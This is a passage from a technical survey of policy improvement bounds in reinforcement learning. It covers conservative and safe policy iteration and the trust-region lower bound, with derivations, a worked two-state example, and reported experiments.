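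In practice, people who use the mixture update take larger steps. Scherrer suggests searching for the best $\alpha$ at each round or fixing it at a value such as 0.1, which he says works well. In the two-state example, a first step of 0.1 would raise the return by 0.001, but a step of 0.11 would lower it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright (2016), in *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm*, agree that the recommended step makes progress very slow, and note that the larger steps come with no guarantee.

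A more basic objection concerns the greedy policy chooser. Kakade and Langford require it to come within $\tau$ of the best possible policy advantage for every policy the algorithm passes through, but in practice it can only return policies from a limited class, such as those a given neural network can represent. The class must then contain a nearly greedy policy for each of its members and for their mixtures. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, calls this condition policy completeness and describes it as particularly stringent. It is much stronger than requiring the class to contain an optimal policy.

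The improvement theorem still holds without this condition. Any $\pi'$ with a positive policy advantage gives a guaranteed gain, whatever class it comes from, and a weak chooser only makes the algorithm stop earlier. But the conclusion about the final policy no longer holds. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for some policy classes and tasks of length $H$, any deterministic algorithm that must return a policy from the class needs a number of samples exponential in $H$, even with a good restart distribution.

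Li extends this to classes that do contain an optimal policy. In Li's construction, the agent earns a reward from the normal start only if it gets the first half of a long sequence of actions exactly right. Restarts in the second half give the same average reward whatever the agent does. The agent can learn from restarts in the first half only if it already knows all the correct actions that follow, including those in the second half, which it has no other way to learn. It therefore has to guess, although the restart distribution samples every state at least a quarter as often as any policy visits it. The preprint sketches the proofs and omits the formal information-theoretic argument, and Li states that the results came from the language model GPT 5.6 Pro.

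Requiring a mixture policy is a further restriction. Schulman and colleagues remark that people rarely use mixture policies in practice, and a gradient step on a neural network's weights does not produce one. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, add that the guarantees often fail once an algorithm replaces exact tables of values with fitted functions, and that the algorithm can then diverge, oscillate or converge to a poor policy. Kakade and Langford's version is partly protected from this because it measures the policy advantage from fresh runs before each update instead of taking it from the fitted function. It therefore needs a new batch of experience for every update, even though each step size is only a few thousandths.

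## Safe policy iteration

Safe policy iteration keeps the mixture update of conservative policy iteration but replaces the worst-case quantities in the bound with smaller ones, so each policy update can be larger. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) proposed two versions of the algorithm. Metelli and colleagues added a third, tightened the bound and worked out how much data each version needs.

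### What "safe" means

An algorithm is safe in this sense if no update lowers the return. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) point out in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that this definition assumes the reward accounts for every kind of damage. If it does, and the first policy is safe, all later policies are safe too.

A bound on policy improvement does not ensure that the agent avoids harm. If the reward leaves out some kind of damage, an update can make that damage more frequent and still satisfy the bound. The bound also concerns average return, which can rise while a rare disaster becomes more likely, as long as ordinary runs improve enough. Papini and colleagues note that other researchers give the agent a safety signal separate from the reward, or add constraints to the optimization.

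"Safe policy improvement", the subject of *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), is a different problem from safe policy iteration. It means finding a policy from a fixed dataset that very probably beats the policy that collected the data. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the name "safe policy iteration" for another algorithm, which keeps a separate cost within limits.

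### How far the state distribution can move

The derivation starts by limiting the shift in states that makes the surrogate objective inaccurate. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states, and let $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $\pi$. The discounted state distribution satisfies a balance equation:

$$d_\pi(s')=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,P_\pi(s'\mid s).$$

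Subtracting this equation from the same one for $\pi'$ gives

$$d_{\pi'}-d_\pi=\gamma\,(d_{\pi'}-d_\pi)\,P_{\pi'}+\gamma\,d_\pi\,(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi).$$

The first term on the right is the existing difference, carried one step forward. Both distributions pass through the same transitions $P_{\pi'}$, which cannot push them further apart. The last term is the new difference that arises when the agent acts differently in a state that the old policy visits. Moving some probability from one action to another moves at most the same amount of probability between next states, so this term is at most $\gamma$ times the average change in the policy:

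$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Together these give $\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi'},d_\pi)\le\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi'},d_\pi)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi'},d_\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}.$$

The 2013 bound used the largest policy change in any state. The average change over the states that $\pi$ visits is never larger, and the agent can estimate it from its sample of those states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) contains an earlier bound that uses the average.

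### The improvement bound

As before, $f(s)$ is the new policy's average advantage in state $s$. The policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$ averages it over $d_\pi$, the performance difference lemma over $d_{\pi'}$. Going from $d_\pi$ to $d_{\pi'}$ moves a share $\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi'},d_\pi)$ of the agent's time from some states to others. The worst case is that all of this time moves from the state with the largest $f$ to the state with the smallest, so the loss is at most that share times the span of $f$:

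$$\mathrm{sp}(f)=\max_s f(s)-\min_s f(s).$$

With the limit on the state distribution, this gives

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}\;\mathrm{sp}(f)\right).$$

This penalty contains the span of $f$, which is never larger than the $2\varepsilon$ in Kakade and Langford's penalty, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of $f$. If the new policy has the same advantage in every state, the span is zero and so is the penalty, because it then makes no difference which states the agent visits. If $\pi'$ is exactly greedy, $f$ is never negative, so the span is at most $\varepsilon$.

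In the two-state example, $f$ is 0.1 in state 1 and $-1$ in state 2 for the policy that plays "go" and "bad", so the span is 1.1. When the agent mixes in a share $\alpha$ of that policy, $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ is $\alpha$, and $f$ and its span also shrink by the factor $\alpha$. The bound is

$$10\,\big(0.1\alpha-9\times\alpha\times1.1\alpha\big)=\alpha-99\alpha^2.$$

This bound is positive for steps up to about 0.010, compared with 0.0056 for the simplified bound $\alpha-180\alpha^2$ of conservative policy iteration. The exact change is $\alpha-9.9\alpha^2$, so the penalty is exactly ten times too large. Using the span removes the slack that came from the advantages, but the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the state distribution remains.

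The new bound is sometimes worse than the older one. If the example is changed so that the agent never returns from state 2, Kakade and Langford's full theorem is exact and allows steps up to 0.11, while the span bound allows only 0.056. Metelli and colleagues compare their guaranteed gain with the simplified form that conservative policy iteration optimizes, and their gain is never smaller than the one that form guarantees.

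### The step size in closed form

For a mixture, the bound is a parabola in $\alpha$, as in conservative policy iteration. Writing $\mathbb{A}$, $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ and $\mathrm{sp}(f)$ for the target policy $\pi'$, the peak is at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{2\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}\,\mathrm{sp}(f)},\qquad\text{where the gain is at least}\qquad\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{4\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}\,\mathrm{sp}(f)}.$$

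If $\alpha^*$ is above 1, the agent switches completely to the target. For the target "go" and "bad" the best step is 0.0051, with a guaranteed gain of 0.0025.

The step size $\alpha^*$ grows as the policy approaches its target. Halfway to a fixed target, the policy advantage, the distance and the span have each roughly halved. The numerator has then fallen to about a half and the denominator to about a quarter, so $\alpha^*$ has roughly doubled. In conservative policy iteration, by contrast, the step size shrinks with the policy advantage and never reaches 1.

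In the two-state example, an agent with exact values always has "go" and "good" as its greedy target. The formula raises the probability of "go" by exactly $1/18$ each round, so the agent reaches the optimal policy after 18 rounds. Conservative policy iteration, even with the true $\varepsilon$, would close only 1.5% to 2.8% of the remaining distance per round and would never reach the optimal policy.

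Metelli and colleagues prove that the algorithm with a single coefficient reaches the optimum in finitely many rounds if the optimal policy is unique and every policy visits every state. Their general convergence rate is much weaker. After $N$ rounds, the gap to the optimum is at most $8\gamma/\big(N\Delta^2(1-\gamma)^3\big)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. With 50 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, the starting distribution alone guarantees only $\Delta\ge0.002$. At $\Delta=0.002$, this bound falls below 1 after 1.8 billion rounds.

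### One coefficient, or one per state, or one per action

With a single coefficient, the agent has to shift its policy towards "bad" in state 2 by as much as it shifts towards "go" in state 1. If it can instead keep its policy in state 2 unchanged, $f$ is $0.1\alpha$ in state 1 and zero in state 2, the span falls from $1.1\alpha$ to $0.1\alpha$, and the bound becomes $\alpha-9\alpha^2$.

| Update | Guaranteed change | Positive up to | Best step | Gain at least |
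|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | $\alpha-180\alpha^2$ | 0.0056 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
| Span bound, same step in both states | $\alpha-99\alpha^2$ | 0.010 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 |
| Span bound, state 2 unchanged | $\alpha-9\alpha^2$ | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

The exact change for the last update is $\alpha/(1+0.9\alpha)$, which is positive for every step and largest for the full switch.

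The three algorithms differ in what the agent may vary. USPI uses one mixing coefficient for all states, SSPI uses one per state, and SASPI uses one per state and action. Choosing many coefficients at once to maximize the span bound leads to two interlocking maximizations over the states, with no simple solution. For SSPI and SASPI, Metelli and colleagues therefore use a looser bound. It assumes that rewards are not negative, and it contains the largest policy change in any state, $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$, and the largest action value, $Q_{\max}$:

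$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2\,Q_{\max}\right).$$

The penalty in the bound depends only on the largest policy change in any state, so changes up to that size in other states don't increase it. SSPI therefore searches for a single number, the largest change that it will allow. In every visited state where the target has a positive advantage, the agent moves towards the target by that amount, or all the way if the target is closer. It leaves the policy unchanged in all other states. The bound is a piecewise quadratic function of this number with a single peak, which the algorithm finds by going through the points where the pieces meet.

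SASPI also chooses which actions gain and lose probability. In a five-action example from Metelli and colleagues, the agent can move 0.2 of the probability. The target gives the worst action more probability than the current policy does, so the agent does not change that action's probability. It takes 0.1 each from the second-worst and third-worst actions and gives it all to the best. With only two actions, SASPI is the same as SSPI. With an exactly greedy target, SASPI maximizes the looser bound over all policies.

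SSPI's looser bound can outweigh the benefit of its extra freedom. In the two-state example $Q_{\max}$ is 10.1, so the bound is $\alpha-1818\alpha^2$, and SSPI would need around 8,000 rounds, compared with 18 for USPI. The bound also changes when a constant is added to the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged but raises $Q_{\max}$ by 10, which roughly halves the step.

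### Experiments with exact values

Metelli and colleagues first compared the algorithms on the chain walk, a row of states in which the agent chooses "left" or "right" and moves the other way one time in ten. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters one of two states, each a quarter of the way from an end. With 50 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and exact values, ordinary policy iteration needed one round. USPI needed 44, and SSPI and SASPI, which are identical here because there are only two actions, needed more than 100. USPI with the looser bound needed almost 300. Separate coefficients reduced the number of rounds by up to two thirds, but the tighter bound reduced it more. Conservative policy iteration was far slower than all of these, and it was also the slowest on chains of 10, 20 and 50 states with three different discount factors.

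The prison domain is a five-by-five grid with four actions. The outer cells and the centre cell are absorbing and carry negative rewards, so the agent does best by staying in the eight free cells, but random moves keep pushing it out. With exact values, USPI was again the fastest of the cautious algorithms and conservative policy iteration the slowest. SASPI beat SSPI here because having four actions allowed several ways to shift probability between actions.

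Ordinary policy iteration was easily the fastest method in both domains, as expected when the values are exact. These experiments measure only how much each bound slows policy iteration.

### What the guarantee costs in data

An agent that learns from experience does not know the span or $Q_{\max}$, because both depend on states that it may never visit. Metelli and colleagues replace $Q_{\max}$ with the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, and use this version of the looser bound for all three algorithms. The agent then has to estimate only advantages. If its estimate $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ of the policy advantage is accurate to within $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, it subtracts that margin, and the best step for USPI is

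$$\alpha^*=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{4\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2}\left(\hat{\mathbb{A}}-\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

If the target policy differs completely from the current policy in some state, $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ is 1 and USPI takes the same cautious step as conservative policy iteration. It improves on that step only as the two policies get closer. The agent stops when $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ falls below $\tau/(1-\gamma)$.

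To choose a target among $|\Pi|$ candidates with $n$ actions, the agent samples in the same way as in conservative policy iteration. The number of runs that it needs is

$$N=\frac{32\,n^2}{9\tau^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

each cut off after $\log_\gamma(\tau/24)$ steps. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent bounded numbers can stray from its true mean. The guarantee then holds for one round with probability $1-\delta$. To cover all rounds, the agent can use the failure probability $6\delta/(\pi^2i^2)$ in round $i$, with $\pi$ here the number 3.14…, since these add up to $\delta$.

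In the two-state example the policy advantage is 0.1, so $\tau$ has to be below 0.01 for any step at all. With $\tau=0.005$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula requires about 2.5 million runs of 81 steps. After those 200 million steps the agent may move by $\alpha=0.00014$, with a guaranteed gain of 0.000035 on a return of 10. (The formulas assume rewards of at most 1, so with a reward of 1.1 these figures are slightly too favourable.)

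For an already fixed target, Metelli and colleagues give a less demanding estimate, but the formula as printed is biased because it draws actions from the current policy without correcting for how often that policy takes them. In the two-state example, the current policy always plays "stay", and the formula gives $(0-1)\times10=-10$ instead of 0.1.

SSPI and SASPI need separate runs from every state with every action. This multiplies the data needed by the number of state–action pairs and requires a simulator that can place the agent in any state, which Kakade and Langford wanted to avoid. To reduce the data needed, Metelli and colleagues suggest grouping states and actions so that each group shares one estimate.

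### Experiments with estimated values

Metelli and colleagues used these theoretical sample sizes on a four-state chain and averaged over 10 runs from random starting policies. SSPI reached the optimal return, 1.80 for $\gamma=0.5$ and 2.57 for $\gamma=0.65$, at every accuracy they tried. Each cell below gives the number of rounds and the final return.

| $\gamma$ | $\tau$ | Conservative policy iteration | USPI | SSPI |
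|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 261.9 rounds, 1.59 | 16.5 rounds, 1.60 | 15.0 rounds, 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 82.2 rounds, 1.27 | 20.9 rounds, 1.29 | 28.0 rounds, 1.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 415.5 rounds, 2.14 | 46.5 rounds, 2.16 | 43.0 rounds, 2.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.125 | 118.6 rounds, 1.47 | 49.0 rounds, 1.49 | 248.9 rounds, 2.57 |

USPI was much faster than conservative policy iteration but ended at almost the same return, because both stop when the average advantage drops below the same threshold. With $\gamma=0.65$ and $\tau=0.125$, both reached less than 60% of the optimal return. SSPI checks the advantage in each state separately, so averaging cannot hide a large advantage in one state.

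The paper reports about 1.9 million steps per round for USPI and 13.3 million for SSPI at $\tau=0.05$, for both discount factors. These counts match its formulas for $\gamma=0.9$, but for $\gamma=0.5$ the formulas give about 0.3 million and 2.2 million. Over a whole training run, that comes to roughly 77 million steps for conservative policy iteration, 5 million for USPI and 32 million for SSPI, on a problem with four states and two actions.

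In another test on the four-state chain, the agent fitted the action values with a quadratic function of the state's number, which cannot represent them exactly. Ordinary approximate policy iteration alternated between two equally poor policies. USPI and SSPI reached the optimum, and conservative policy iteration moved slowly towards it. But conservative policy iteration with a constant step of 0.5, the best of four values that Metelli and colleagues tried, also reached the optimum, very quickly and without oscillating. This version has no guarantee, and the user has to find the right constant first.

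For the larger problems, Metelli and colleagues did not use the sample sizes the theory requires. In the prison domain, the chooser would have had to compare $4^{25}$ deterministic policies, or $4^8=65{,}536$ ignoring the absorbing cells. They used 10,000 steps per round for USPI and 260,050 for SSPI and SASPI, so the guarantee did not cover these runs. Approximate policy iteration kept switching between the optimal policy and worse ones. SASPI did best and was very stable, SSPI came next, and USPI was only slightly faster than conservative policy iteration. A constant step of 0.05 again gave good results very quickly, though it ended slightly below SASPI.

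The Blackjack experiment tested the algorithms with very few target policies. The game had 260 states and three actions (hit, stand and double), and the only targets were three fixed policies: one that mostly stands, one that mostly hits, and one that hits but doubles on some hands. Metelli and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.8 to reduce the penalty. Approximate policy iteration oscillated among the three policies, while USPI and conservative policy iteration settled on a mixture of them. SSPI and SASPI learned faster and found better policies because they could follow a different target in each state. USPI would need about $10^{73}$ targets to have the same range of policies.

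All of these problems are small. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) describes algorithms of this family as mostly of theoretical value, because optimization or estimation becomes intractable when the state and action spaces are large or continuous. Even on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a state-of-the-art algorithm with a monotonic improvement guarantee performed worse than a heuristic one.

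## The trust-region lower bound

Conservative policy iteration and safe policy iteration both build the new policy by mixing the current policy with another, which does not suit neural networks. Averaging the weights of two policy networks does not average the action probabilities they output, so an exact mixture requires keeping every network that has gone into it. After 200 updates, there may be 201 networks to keep.

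Often no single network of the same kind can represent a mixture of policy networks. For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues trained networks that output the mean of a Gaussian distribution over joint torques. If one such policy's torques cluster tightly around −1 and another's around +1, their mixture has two peaks, so no single Gaussian can match it.

The proof for conservative policy iteration uses the mixing weight only to limit how often the new policy departs from the old one. Any two policies have such a limit, whether or not one is a mixture containing the other. Schulman and colleagues therefore replace the mixing weight with the largest total variation (TV) distance between the old policy $\pi$ and the new policy $\pi'$ in any state:

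$$\alpha=\max_s\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad \varepsilon=\max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|.$$

Their Theorem 1 then reads

$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

In this section $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any single action. In conservative policy iteration it was the largest average advantage of the target policy, which is never larger than the value used here. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate objective to be reliable.

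### The proof by coupling

Two similar policies rarely disagree if they choose actions using the same random numbers. Suppose the old policy plays "stay" with probability 0.9 and "go" with probability 0.1, while the new one plays them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. One random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines both actions. Both policies play "stay" if it is below 0.8 and "go" if it is above 0.9. Otherwise, the old policy plays "stay" and the new one plays "go". Each policy keeps its own probabilities, but they disagree with probability 0.1, which is their TV distance. A joint draw that preserves both distributions is called a coupling, and any two distributions have a coupling in which the two draws differ with probability exactly equal to the TV distance.

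As before, let $f(s)$ be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$. Since $\pi$ has no advantage over itself, $f(s)$ is also the expected difference between the advantage of the new policy's action and that of the old policy's action. The difference is zero when the two actions agree. When they disagree, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, it is at most $2\varepsilon$. Hence

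$$|f(s)|\le 2\alpha\varepsilon.$$

Now run both policies from the same starting state, with the same random numbers for their actions and for the environment. They pass through identical states until they first disagree. The probability that they have disagreed at least once before step $t$ is at most $\rho_t=1-(1-\alpha)^t$. If they have not, $f(s_t)$ is the same in both runs. If they have, the two values of $f$ differ by at most $4\alpha\varepsilon$. Therefore

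$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f(s_t)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s_t)]\Big|\le 4\alpha\varepsilon\,\rho_t.$$

By the performance difference lemma, $J(\pi')-J(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of the first expectation over time. The surrogate's gain is the discounted sum of the second. The series for $\rho_t$ is the same as in conservative policy iteration, so

$$|J(\pi')-L_\pi(\pi')|\ \le\ 4\alpha\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\rho_t=\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}\ \le\ \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

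The penalty contains $\alpha^2$ because the surrogate correctly accounts for the first departure from the old policy. An advantage is the gain from departing once, in a state the old policy reaches, and then returning to the old policy. An error arises only if the new policy departs a second time, and the probability of two departures within a given number of steps is of order $\alpha^2$. In the two-state example, the error arises only if the agent plays "go" and then "bad".

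Schulman and colleagues also give a proof with matrices, in which the two departures are visible in the algebra. Let $G$ be the matrix that records the discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state under $\pi$, let $G'$ be the same for $\pi'$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their transition matrices. Then $G'=G+\gamma G\Delta G'$. Substituting this equation into itself gives

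$$G'=G+\gamma G\Delta G+\gamma^2G\Delta G\Delta G'.$$

The first two terms reproduce the surrogate, and the last term is the error. The error contains $\Delta$ twice, and each $\Delta$ contributes a factor of at most $2\alpha$, which gives the same constant of 4.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, quote the theorem with the same $\varepsilon$ but a constant of 2, which is too small. A counterexample has $\gamma=0.9$ and two states, X and Y, with the agent starting in X. In each state the old policy plays a neutral action with probability 0.998, and a good action with advantage +1 and a bad action with advantage −1 with probability 0.001 each. The good action in X moves the agent to Y permanently, and every other action leaves it where it is. The new policy shifts the bad action's 0.001 to the good action in X and does the opposite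 in Y. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.01964, but the true gain is 0.01929. The error is 0.00035, which is within the 0.00036 allowed by the constant 4 but exceeds the 0.00018 allowed by the constant 2. Qi and colleagues' own bounds for language models do not depend on this constant.

### The KL form

Since $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$, the theorem also holds with the largest KL divergence in any state:

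$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-C\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound still holds with half of this $C$, by Pinsker's inequality. It also holds with the divergence taken from new to old, because the TV distance is symmetric.

The KL divergence is easier to optimize than the TV distance, which has a kink where the two policies are equal. Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025) identify this lack of smoothness as an obstacle to analysing methods that use TV in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*. However, a limit on KL is stricter than a limit on TV, so the KL form rules out more policies.

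### Why the return cannot fall

At round $i$ the agent has the policy $\pi_i$. Call the right-hand side of the KL form

$$M_i(\pi)=L_{\pi_i}(\pi)-C\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

At $\pi=\pi_i$ the surrogate equals the true return and the divergence is zero, so $M_i(\pi_i)=J(\pi_i)$. Everywhere else $M_i$ lies at or below the true return. If the agent chooses $\pi_{i+1}$ to maximize $M_i$, then

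$$J(\pi_{i+1})\ \ge\ M_i(\pi_{i+1})\ \ge\ M_i(\pi_i)=J(\pi_i).$$

The first inequality is the theorem. The second holds because $\pi_i$ was one of the candidates. Statisticians call this scheme minorization–maximization. It builds a lower bound that equals the true function at the current point, moves to the point that maximizes the bound, and repeats.

Any policy with $M_i(\pi)\ge M_i(\pi_i)$ is enough for monotonic improvement, so the agent does not need to find the exact maximum. It can also restrict its search to neural networks of a fixed shape, because the current network always belongs to that class. Improvement in conservative policy iteration did not depend on the policy class either.

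The argument does not guarantee progress, since staying at $\pi_i$ satisfies it. If the policy varies smoothly with its weights and gives every action some probability, a small step in the weights changes the surrogate in proportion to the step size and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the step size. Some small step therefore raises $M_i$ unless the gradient of the surrogate is zero. At $\pi_i$ this gradient equals the gradient of the return, so the agent can still stop at a poor policy where the gradient is zero.

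### What the guarantee assumes

The argument requires exact advantages, a maximum over every state, and a known $\varepsilon$.

Taking a smaller step does not correct for errors in the estimated advantages. If the estimated advantage of "go" is 0.1 but the true value is −0.1, every step towards "go" lowers the return. The penalty cannot make up for this, because it shrinks with $\alpha^2$ while the error in the surrogate shrinks only with $\alpha$. Schulman and colleagues leave estimation error out of their theorem and remark that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* shows that if the estimated advantages in state $s$ are wrong by at most $c(s)$, the penalty needs an extra term of $2c(s)$ times the TV distance in that state. For a step from "stay" to "go" with an estimated gain of 0.1, no step size guarantees an improvement once $c$ reaches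 0.05.

The maximum over states matters because a policy can change in places where the agent has no data. Suppose that in the two-state example the new policy plays "go" one time in a thousand, and always plays "bad" in state 2. The agent has only ever seen state 1, where the TV distance is 0.001. If it used 0.001 for $\alpha$, it would compute a guaranteed gain of 0.00064, but the return actually falls from 10 to 9.91. The true $\alpha$ is 1, and with that value the theorem allows for any loss possible in this problem.

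Neural networks make such changes likely because the same weights determine the behaviour in every state, so an update fitted to the visited states changes the others too. Checking the maximum directly is also infeasible. Iwaki and Asada (2017) point out in *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* that it would require computing the divergence at every point of the state space.

The constant $\varepsilon$ has the same problem. The agent can replace it with the largest advantage the rewards allow, as in conservative policy iteration, but the steps are then much smaller. Or it can use the largest advantage it has observed, which is 0.1 in state 1 of the two-state example. The formula then gives a step of 0.014 and a supposed minimum gain of 0.007. The return does rise here, but only because the bound is so loose. If "bad" gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, the agent would see the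 same data and take the same step, and its return would fall by 0.16.

### An average in place of a maximum

Joshua Achiam removed the maximum over states from the measure of policy change in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the result to train neural networks under safety constraints. With $\varepsilon_{\pi'}=\max_s|f(s)|$, the bound is

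$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\!\left[f(s)-\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_{\pi'}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

The proof is the same as for the later bound of safe policy iteration, except that $2\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ replaces the span of $f$. Replacing the average change with $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ with its upper limit $2\alpha\varepsilon$, gives Schulman and colleagues' theorem. Murphy begins his account of policy improvement methods with the version that uses the average change.

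The average suits an agent that learns from samples. The states it visits under $\pi$ are draws from $d_\pi$, provided it weights or stops its runs according to the discount. At each state, it can compute the TV distance from the two networks without acting again. The sample mean is then an unbiased estimate of the average over $d_\pi$, and the agent can follow its gradient. The maximum has neither property. The largest change among the sampled states can't exceed the largest change overall, and can fall far below it if the agent misses a single state.

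The average form also does not require exact values, because Achiam's theorem holds for any function $g$ of the state in place of $V_\pi$. The theorem replaces the advantage of an action with the average of $R(s,a)+\gamma g(s')-g(s)$ over the next states $s'$. An agent can therefore use a rough value network as $g$ and estimate the surrogate from observed transitions, with no bias from the network's errors. If $g$ equaled the new policy's value function, the penalty would be zero and the bound would be exact.

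The bound still contains a maximum over states, in $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$, which *Align and Filter* (2026) calls challenging to evaluate. In the example where the new policy always plays "bad" in state 2, the average TV distance is 0.001 and $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ is 1. The bound allows a loss of 0.179, and the true loss is 0.088. The bound holds only because $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ includes state 2. An agent that took the maximum only over visited states would use 0.0001 instead of 1 and compute a guaranteed gain of 0.00098.

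*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* turns the bound into an algorithm by replacing $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ with the larger constant $\varepsilon$, so that the penalty coefficient no longer depends on the new policy. When $\gamma$ is above one half, this replacement prevents the algorithm from ever changing the policy. The average advantage $f(s)$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the TV distance in $s$, while the penalty is $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the same distance, so the penalty exceeds any possible gain. Achiam's bound itself does not have this problem, because $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ shrinks along with the step. The paper reports no experiments.

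Lascu and colleagues look for a penalty that averages the squared TV distance, which would be small for small steps even if $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ is not. The penalty they obtain also needs an average over the states that the agent reaches by following the old policy for a while, departing from it once, and then following the new policy. The agent has no sample of those states. If their distribution never exceeds a known multiple of $d_\pi$, the agent can bound the second average by that multiple of the first. In the two-state example no such multiple exists, because the old policy never visits state 2 but this distribution gives it positive probability.

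Pinsker's inequality also gives a KL version of the average bound. Because the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\mathrm{TV}]\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\mathrm{KL}]}.$$

Achiam and colleagues derive from this a limit on how much one update can reduce the return. Suppose that the agent maximizes the surrogate among the policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. Keeping the current policy is always an option, so the surrogate gain is never negative. The return can still fall, but by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_{\pi'}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 12.7 times $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ for $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

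Iwaki and Asada extend the older kind of bound to an agent that adds data from an earlier policy $\beta$ to its own. Let $w$ be the share of fresh data, and write $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ for the largest TV distance in any state. The penalty is proportional to

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(\pi',\pi)\,\Big[w\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(\pi',\pi)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(\pi',\beta)\Big].$$

The second term shrinks only in proportion to the step, because the distance to $\beta$ does not go to zero as $\pi'$ approaches $\pi$. If $\beta$ is far from $\pi$ and supplies much of the data, the penalty can exceed the gain at every step size.

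### The bounds in the two-state example

The old policy again plays "stay" and "good", with $\gamma=0.9$. The new policy follows the old one with probability $1-\alpha$ and plays "go" and "bad" with probability $\alpha$, so the TV distance is $\alpha$ in both states and the surrogate rises by $\alpha$. The action "bad" has the largest absolute advantage, so $\varepsilon=1$ and the penalty is $(4\times0.9/0.01)\alpha^2=360\alpha^2$. The guaranteed change is $\alpha-360\alpha^2$, which is positive for $\alpha$ between 0 and about 0.0028.

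The KL form of the bound does not guarantee improvement for any step size. The old policy is deterministic, and the new policy takes the same action with probability $1-\alpha$, so the KL divergence from old to new is $-\ln(1-\alpha)$, which is slightly more than $\alpha$. The penalty is therefore more than $360\alpha$, while the gain is $\alpha$. The penalty still exceeds the gain if Pinsker's inequality is used to halve the constant, and the KL divergence from new to old is infinite.

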